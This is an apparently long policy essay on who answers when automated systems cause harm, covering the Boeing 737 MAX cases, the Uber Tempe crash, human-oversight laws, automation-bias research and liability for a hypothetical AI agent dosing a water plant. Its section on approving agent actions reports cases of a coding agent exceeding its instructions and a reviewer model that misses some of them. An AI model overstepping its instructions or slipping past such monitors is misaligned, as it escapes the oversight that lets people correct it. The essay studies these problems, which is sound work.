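The person who went to prison was a driver, Koua Fong Lee. In June 2006, his Toyota Camry sped up an exit ramp in St Paul, Minnesota, and hit another car, killing three people. Lee insisted that he had been pressing the brake, but his own lawyer suggested to the jury that he might have pressed the accelerator by mistake. The jury convicted him of vehicular homicide, and the judge sentenced him to eight years.

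After Toyota's recalls, other owners told similar stories about cars like Lee's. A judge ordered a new trial in August 2010, prosecutors declined to retry Lee, and he went free after about two and a half years in prison. In 2015, a federal jury found Toyota 60% responsible for the crash and Lee 40%, and awarded about $11 million to the victims, their families and Lee.

His car was a 1996 model with a throttle cable, so his case has no bearing on whether the electronic throttle was at fault. The plaintiffs alleged that a defective plastic pulley could make the cable stick. The case does show how easily a court can treat the driver as the cause when a machine's failure leaves no visible evidence, a tendency discussed in a later section as the moral crumple zone.

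### Boeing's MCAS

The engines of the Boeing 737 MAX are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward, which in some manoeuvres made the nose rise more readily than pilots would expect. Boeing's engineers added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that airlines could switch pilots to it without simulator training.

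MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A small vane on each side of the fuselage measures this angle, but MCAS used only one of the two on any given flight. Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. That version activated only if a second kind of sensor also registered high acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, test flights showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speeds, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover them, removed the acceleration requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could push the nose down again after five seconds.

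Boeing treated pilots as the backup for MCAS, assuming in its hazard analysis that they would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it within about four seconds. It therefore rated such a failure "major" in normal flight, which did not require the detailed fault analysis reserved for worse hazards. The software received less care because a human was expected to react, as happens with car drivers under ISO 26262. According to congressional investigators, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing kept the assumption. It also left MCAS out of the flight manual, so pilots were responsible for catching the failures of a system they did not know existed.

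On 29 October 2018, a replacement sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA then reminded airlines of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting its electric power. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, and it allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after takeoff. The crew cut the power as instructed, could not turn the stabiliser by hand, and switched the power back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

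Boeing could have prevented both crashes by connecting the second sensor, and the FAA could have prevented at least the second crash by grounding the aircraft. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the single sensor, the assumption about pilots and the missing information in the manual. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) gave a much narrower explanation, that pilots were unfamiliar with Boeing's changes to MCAS. That fits a criminal case about what Boeing had hidden, but it doesn't explain why one faulty vane could put an aircraft into a dive.

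#### The criminal case

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for their acts. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, it had to improve its compliance programme and pay $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal fine, some $500 million went to the victims' families and $1.77 billion went to Boeing's airline customers.

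One of the two employees was Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. He had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training. In 2016, when he found in a simulator that MCAS also worked at low speed, he wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud for deceiving Boeing's customers into paying for the aircraft. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change. In March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. He is the only person prosecutors have tried over the crashes, and he had no part in choosing the sensor or the 2.5 degrees.

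In May 2024, a few months after a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing disputed this but agreed in July to plead guilty, pay a second fine of $243.6 million and work under an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024. He objected to a diversity provision in the process for choosing the monitor and to the court's small role in supervising the company.

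Instead, the department and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement on 29 May 2025. Boeing agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. The victims' share was about $444.5 million, according to Hoodline's *Boeing crash families shot down as appeals court slams door on case* (2026). The rest covered the second fine and the company's own safety and quality programmes. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant, so the deal had no independent monitor, as Fortune (2025) reported.

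O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse, but he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Some of the families took the matter to the Fifth Circuit, which ruled against them on 31 March 2026. The judges held that the complaint about the 2021 agreement was moot, since Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, and that they had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The families' lawyer protested that the same court had rejected their challenge as premature in 2023 and was now telling them they were too late (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May 2026, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*,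 2026).

#### The civil cases

Boeing admitted in the lawsuits over the Ethiopian Airlines crash that it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition, so juries had only to decide how much it owed. It settled nearly all of the cases confidentially. In November 2025, a Chicago jury reached the first verdict, awarding more than $28 million to the estate of Shikha Garg, a UN environmental worker. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim’s Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025) puts the total at about $35.8 million with interest.

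In May 2026, another jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24. According to the lawyers' breakdown in Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family of 737 MAX* (2026), $21 million was for what she went through on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for her family's grief. The court had dismissed the family's claims for punitive damages against Boeing executives and suppliers, and the lawyers said they would appeal. In August, a jury awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, an Irish UN employee, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had led the families' petition to the Fifth Circuit. Only two lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash then remained, and the last one over the Lion Air crash had ended in February,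 according to Știrile ProTV's *Boeing, obligată să plătească 29 de milioane de dolari familiei unei victime*.

Customers accusing Boeing of fraud have had less success at trial. The Polish airline LOT sued for $250 million, claiming that Boeing had misrepresented the MAX. A Seattle jury rejected the claim in May 2026, in what Khaleej Times' *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit* (2026) describes as the first such suit by a carrier to reach trial. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air are pursuing a similar claim that Boeing overstated the aircraft's safety, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*.

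Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, lost his job in December 2019. In 2022, he paid $1 million and Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they had misled investors about the safety of the MAX. Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors for neglecting to oversee safety. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company.

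### Did the penalties follow the unsafe decision?

Critics of these outcomes claim that the authorities punished companies for deceiving regulators and customers, not for giving software a safety duty it could not safely hold. The table compares the software's duty in each case with the payments and punishments that followed.

| Case | Safety duty of the software | Backup | Who paid or was punished | On what ground |
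|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Keep the beam off unless the turntable is in place | None independent of the software | AECL: settlements, redesign | Injuries; defective machine |
| Toyota, mats and pedals | None | Driver | Toyota: $1.2 billion | Deceiving the public |
| Toyota, Bookout | Open the throttle only as far as the driver asks | Driver's brakes | Toyota: $3 million and a settlement | Defective throttle system, cause disputed |
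| Koua Fong Lee | None | Driver | Lee: two and a half years in prison; Toyota: most of $11 million | Vehicular homicide, later set aside; defective car |
| MCAS, criminal case | Push the nose down only when the angle is too high | Pilots who had not heard of MCAS | Boeing: two fines of $243.6 million, plus compensation; Forkner acquitted | Deceiving the FAA; for Forkner, deceiving airlines |
| MCAS, civil cases | The same | The same | Boeing: verdicts and settlements | Deaths caused by an unsafe aircraft |

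The claim is right about criminal penalties. Every criminal fine in the table was for deception, and no prosecutor brought a charge over the missing interlocks or the single sensor. One likely reason is that it is easier to prove that a company hid a fact than that its design was criminally careless, especially if the regulator had approved the design. American law also played a part. After the Überlingen collision, by contrast, a Swiss court convicted Skyguide managers of negligent homicide for how they had organised the work.

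Compensation was mostly for harm caused by a product, whether or not its maker had lied, as it was for Bookout, the Therac-25 patients and the families of the Ethiopian passengers. The directors' settlement concerned their oversight of safety, although they did not pay it themselves. But victims must be able to show what went wrong to be compensated, which is easier with MCAS, whose commands the flight recorders captured, than with a throttle malfunction that leaves no record.

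Regulators came closest to dealing with the allocation of safety responsibilities to software, using powers that lawyers do not regard as punishment. The FDA made AECL install the interlocks it had left out of the Therac-25. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months and cleared it only after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and let pilots overpower it. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, over 35 times its two criminal fines combined.

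Punishing deception is still relevant to safety. In STAMP's terms, the FAA is a controller whose process model depends on feedback from manufacturers. Boeing's employees hid how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, which left the agency with an outdated model, and it then approved a training plan that didn't mention the system. Toyota's deception likewise kept the road safety regulator from ordering a recall. Penalties for lying help keep this feedback accurate, but they don't apply to a company that makes an unsafe decision openly, or one that sincerely believes its own assurances, as AECL's engineers may have done.

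The managers of the water plant could be in that position. Suppose they removed the independent shut-off valve because their AI agent had dosed the water correctly for two years, and they reported the change accurately to the regulator. They would have repeated AECL's mistake without deceiving anyone. If the authorities behaved as they did in these three cases, the managers would not be prosecuted. The town would depend on the regulator to read the report and order them to put the valve back. If that didn't happen, the town would have to rely on lawsuits after people had fallen ill.

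## Does a legal duty of human oversight secure accountability?

Lawsuits come too late for people who have already fallen ill, so legislators have increasingly required a person to oversee automated decisions as they happen. They usually want the overseer to catch the machine's mistakes, a human being to consider the case of anyone facing a serious decision, and somebody to answer for the result.

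An overseer can meet one of these aims without the others. An overseer who approves everything the machine proposes will catch no mistakes but can still take the blame. A judge who reads a defendant's file carefully treats him with dignity, even if a program would have predicted his behaviour better. When a town's water plant relies on an AI agent, dignity matters much less than whether the operator would notice a bad chemical dose and whether her legal duty to notice makes anyone more careful.

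### What four laws require

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets out the most detailed duty of human oversight. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, including safety components in the water supply, so it would probably apply to a European plant that let an AI agent dose chlorine.

The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, and interpret, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The provider must enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

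The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. The law therefore requires the deployer to give overseers authority as well as the task of oversight.

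Neither duty applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. For machinery, the Commission must instead write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

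The duty generally does not apply to systems already on the market at the relevant date unless their design changes substantially afterwards, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the regulation does not define "substantial". If a private water company buys an agent in 2027 and the supplier replaces its language model in 2029, an engineer would consider it a new controller, but the company could argue that the design is the same.

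Under the penalty rules in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a provider or deployer that breaks these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses. Each member state decides how far to fine public bodies, so a town-owned plant might face no fine. The overseer is not among those who can be fined, but she is not entirely safe. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how closely a person followed the provider's instructions will matter if the system causes harm.

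#### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that other legislation permits. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

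An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes guidance from the British data protection regulator that a decision is not exempt from Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have denied making a decision, while the lender, which did make one, could not have explained the score. The test depends on what actually determined the outcome,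 even if a human was formally involved, but the judges did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly".

The duty falls on the organisation that controls the data, which can face compensation claims and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. An employee who clicks "approve" on its behalf does not face these fines.

#### The pilot in command

American aviation rules instead put the duty on the pilot in command, who under 14 CFR 91.3 is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary, and must explain the deviation in writing if the FAA asks. The FAA can suspend or revoke the licence of a pilot who operates an aircraft carelessly, or seek a civil penalty.

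The rule gives one person responsibility, authority and accountability together, as Leveson recommends. It doesn't guarantee that the pilot has the necessary information. The captains of the two 737 MAXs that crashed had final authority over their aircraft, but the manual did not mention MCAS.

#### California's law on dismissals

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. He had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 as "overly broad", as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. The new law is narrower than the vetoed bill, which also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

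From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If the employer relies primarily on the system, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds the system's output misleading, the employer must discard that output. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software flags an employee as chronically absent, and a reviewer learns from the file that she is on protected leave.

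The reviewer in that example succeeds because she consults a source the software did not use. But the law also lets her corroborate the decision with the "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output." If the timecards are wrong, checking the software's decision against them will confirm the mistake. The water plant has the same problem when the agent and the operator rely on the same chlorine meter.

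The employer pays a $500 penalty for each violation. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. An earlier draft also let workers sue for damages, but legislators removed that provision.

| Law | Who has the duty | Who can face a penalty | Does it penalise the overseer? |
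|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Provider | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Deployer | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation controlling the data | The same organisation | No |
| 14 CFR 91.3 | Pilot in command | Pilot | Yes |
| California SB 947 | Employer | Employer | No |

Only the pilot is both the overseer and the person penalised. The other laws sensibly penalise the organisation, since it chooses the system and decides how many people will watch it. But they leave the overseer accountable mainly to her employer, so they add little public accountability unless regulators check whether the oversight works.

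### Do overseers catch mistakes?

Green examined 41 laws, official guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He found that 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that a human must keep discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely. No policy he examined requires agencies to test, before adopting an algorithm, whether people can oversee it.

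Green then compared the policies with published research and concluded that people mostly cannot do what legislators expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and their overrides tended to be harsher on Black defendants. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong. Green reports one encouraging exception, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

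His review is a selective reading of a large literature, and most of it concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. An operator watching chlorine levels has a more measurable task. Controlled experiments on automation bias are closer to her situation because the researchers know the right answer and decide when the machine will be wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were always right, and half the students also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to about 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without it. They also followed wrong recommendations that the gauges contradicted. The aid made students worse at noticing what it missed, so the human and the machine were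 not independent barriers.

Experienced overseers are better at catching wrong AI suggestions, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

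*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already received 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One randomly assigned group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group's diagnostic scores averaged 73%, against 85% for the first. The study is small, and doctors may consider written cases less carefully than real patients. But it bears directly on Article 14, because the Act's specific remedy for automation bias is awareness, and these doctors had been taught more about AI than most overseers probably will be.

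Making overseers answer for their work seems to do some good, at least for students in a short session, but it would be rash to rely on it for an operator who has worked dozens of night shifts. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found no significant effect from imposing accountability on professional pilots in a simulator, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

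### Approving what an AI agent wants to do

Developers of AI agents have adopted a form of oversight similar to the operator's approval at the water plant. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asks the user for permission before it edits files or runs commands that could do damage. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users approve 93% of these requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

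The figure is weaker evidence of approval fatigue than it looks. If one in a thousand of an agent's requests is harmful, a perfect overseer approves 99.9% of requests, and someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. To tell the two apart, a company would have to plant harmful requests and count how many the user refuses. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into the X-ray scans of ordinary luggage.

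Such a test would probably go badly. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a target object in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A better agent makes dangerous requests less often, so each one is easier to miss.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may be replacing step-by-step approval with the more useful practice of watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. The figures don't measure whether they step in at the right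 moments.

Anthropic responded by having another model review the agent's actions and block dangerous ones. In the company's tests, this reviewer missed about 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the reviewer at least has a miss rate, whereas nobody has published one for the users it replaces. However, the reviewer also runs on an Anthropic model, so it may share some of the agent's blind spots.

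The operator at the water plant cannot carefully check every dose before approving it. An agent that proposes a dose every minute makes 480 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If the operator needs two minutes to check each one against an independent reading, checking them all would take 16 hours. She will approve some or all of the doses without checking them, but the plant's records will show 480 human approvals.

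### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, those records make it easy to blame the overseer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France Flight 447. In 2009, that aircraft's autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors, and the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane.

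Green gives an example from policing. Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams in 2020 because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system immediately blamed the people who had used it. The police chief later said that the investigation had failed, not the technology, and the force disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. Williams also sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone.

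Article 14 of the AI Act has a stronger rule for remote biometric identification, under which two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But if legislators consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it for law enforcement and border control, where a false match can lead to detention.

#### The crash in Tempe

The first death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving test car is a harder test of Elish's idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit her at about 39 miles per hour. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

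The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited a second before acting. The engineers had added this delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms, and they relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime. But the system did not alert the driver until the delay was over, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

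Uber had also removed other safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera recorded the driver, but managers rarely looked at the footage. Five days before Herzberg's death, an operations manager, Robbie Miller, had warned executives by email about the test cars' accidents and their drivers.

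Investigators concluded that Vasquez spent about a third of the drive looking down towards a phone on which a television show was streaming. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was looking at a work device. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and the state's lax oversight contributed. It thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

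In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez does not fully fit Elish's definition, because she had a working brake pedal and time to use it. But she had no say in the design that made her the car's last safeguard. Uber had left her alone at night with a dull task that people do badly, and its managers did not check whether she was doing it. The driver at Angrois was in much the same position, and in both cases the criminal courts ended up convicting only the person at the controls.

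Uber faced some consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, Arizona's governor suspended its tests, and it sold its self-driving division in 2020. When it resumed testing, it put a second person back in each car, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. Any of these changes might have saved Herzberg, and punishing Vasquez would not have brought them about.

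### The case for keeping mandates

It doesn't follow that legislators should drop the duty of oversight. Green rejects that conclusion because an algorithm that nobody watches is no safer. A mandate also has benefits that depend little on the overseer's vigilance. Article 26 requires the water plant to keep somebody on shift who has the authority to intervene. Article 14 requires the supplier to provide a way of stopping the agent safely, so somebody must work out in advance what a safe state is. The duty to keep logs gives investigators the kind of evidence they lacked when they investigated whether software had opened Toyota's throttles.

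A legal duty of human oversight may even protect the overseer. If Article 26 had applied in Arizona, prosecutors and regulators could have asked whether Uber had given Vasquez the necessary support, and if it had not, the company would have been in breach. Without a legal standard for the job, the obvious question after an accident is whether the overseer was paying attention.

Green objects that a mandate also makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that nobody should be using. Officials can praise the system for being more accurate than people, then answer its critics by pointing out that a person checks it. His example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicts reoffending if they also used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the program. Green replies that there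 is no reason to consult the program if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

Both sides can be right, because they describe different effects of the same law. A mandate helps if it makes managers do something they would otherwise have skipped, such as fitting a stop control, but not if it only lets them skip something else. At the water plant, the mandate would do harm if managers removed the independent shut-off valve because an operator now approves every dose.

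### What would make oversight work

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant facts about it, control over her own actions, and intentions that suit the role. A tired operator fails the third condition, and one whose bonus depends on output may fail the fourth. Legislators and engineers usually describe the requirements more practically, as information, authority, time and competence.

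The overseer needs information that doesn't come from the machine. The agent's explanation of why it cut the chlorine dose is not an independent check, and Green's evidence suggests that it might reassure the operator when it shouldn't. A second meter would help her more. It also helps if she forms her own view before seeing the agent's. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better when they had to commit to a preliminary answer first.

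A person has authority only if she is free to use it. A pilot in command, for example, may break the rules in an emergency and explain afterwards. A plant operator will hesitate to press a stop button if she faces a reprimand each time she presses it without good cause. Managers can deal with this by treating needless stops as a normal part of running the plant.

Time is the easiest of the four to calculate and probably the one that organisations neglect most. The operator cannot check 480 doses in a shift, but she could check 20 if the plant's equipment chose the right ones. A conventional program could pass routine doses within a narrow range and hold only the unusual ones for her. She would then fairly often see requests that she has reason to refuse, which should also reduce the misses that Wolfe and colleagues found when targets are rare.

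People tend to lose a skill once a machine does the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had started to use AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors later worked without the AI, they found growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before its introduction. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. New staff may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The plant could have its operators regularly dose by hand, as airlines have pilots practise manual flying.

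Green would go further and put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using it at all and show by experiment that people can oversee it in the proposed way. It would then have to publish the evidence and get the plan approved by the public or an elected body before putting the algorithm into service. For an AI agent at a town's water plant, the elected body would be the council. The managers would run the agent on a simulator, feed it a reading from a fouled meter and a tempting request to widen the alarm threshold, and report how often operators on an ordinary night shift caught its mistakes in time. If the operators usually missed them, the council would know before approving the agent that human oversight was an unreliable safeguard, and that the managers who proposed it knew this too.

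## Who is liable today when an AI agent causes harm?

Suppose the council approves the water plant's AI agent anyway. One night a fouled meter leads the agent to cut the chlorine dose, the operator approves the change without checking, and fifty people fall ill. They can't sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, said at a panel in October 2026, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panel*.

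It may not be obvious which company is liable. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists four candidates: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that turned it into a product, the business that gave it a task and the necessary access, and the employee who started it. The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so the victims there would have to rely on older law. Many states also give public bodies some immunity from lawsuits, so in this example a private company runs the plant.

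### Three ways to sue over one outbreak

#### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the victims must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure injured them. A water company plainly owes a duty to the people who drink its water. To prove the failure, they could point to the single meter and the missing shut-off valve. If the managers had tested their operators as Green proposes and found that the operators usually missed the agent's mistakes, the test report would be the victims' best evidence. But a company that never ran the test would have no report to disclose, so legislators have a reason to require the test.

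It is much less clear how carefully a reasonable company would supervise an AI agent. Courts often look to an industry's standards to decide what is reasonable, but the safety standards for learned systems are mostly advisory or still in draft. The company would also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. That argument is weak if the court asks only whether the company could foresee the kind of harm, since any water engineer knows that a fouled meter can lead to too little chlorine. The argument is stronger for the model's developer, which may not have known that its model was running a water plant.

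#### Product liability

Product liability depends on the condition of the product, so the victims could sue the vendor and the developer without showing that the water company was careless. They would have to persuade a court that the agent is a product and that it was defective.

American courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, but that is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed only where they concerned the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

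In many states, a plaintiff who claims a product was badly designed must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. An expert could point to the faulty line of code in a conventional dosing program and write a better one, but nobody can do that with a large language model. The victims would do better to argue that the vendor should have kept the agent from lowering the dose without a second meter reading. The vendor could reply that the water company chose the meters and decided what the agent could control, so any defect was in the plant.

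#### Agency law

Under the rule of vicarious liability, if the foreman had carelessly underdosed the water, his employer would have to pay even if it had trained and supervised him well. It is doubtful that this rule extends to AI agents. Dickinson Wright explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense.

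Companies cannot disown what their own tools have done, which is why the firm thinks this is bad for them. But a company is not automatically at fault when its tool causes harm. For example, a water company has not been negligent if a well-maintained pump breaks without warning. People harmed by a foreman have to prove only that he was careless, whereas people harmed by an AI agent have to prove that the managers were careless or that the product was defective. Replacing the foreman with an AI agent may therefore make it harder for victims to get compensation, even though the duty and the harm are the same.

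The law may treat vendors differently, because a company can be an agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling hiring software had acted as the agent of the employers who used it. If the court's reasoning extends beyond employment law, a vendor that runs the dosing as a service might count as the water company's agent.

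### The defence that the AI did it

Air Canada is the best-known company to have tried to disclaim responsibility for its software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

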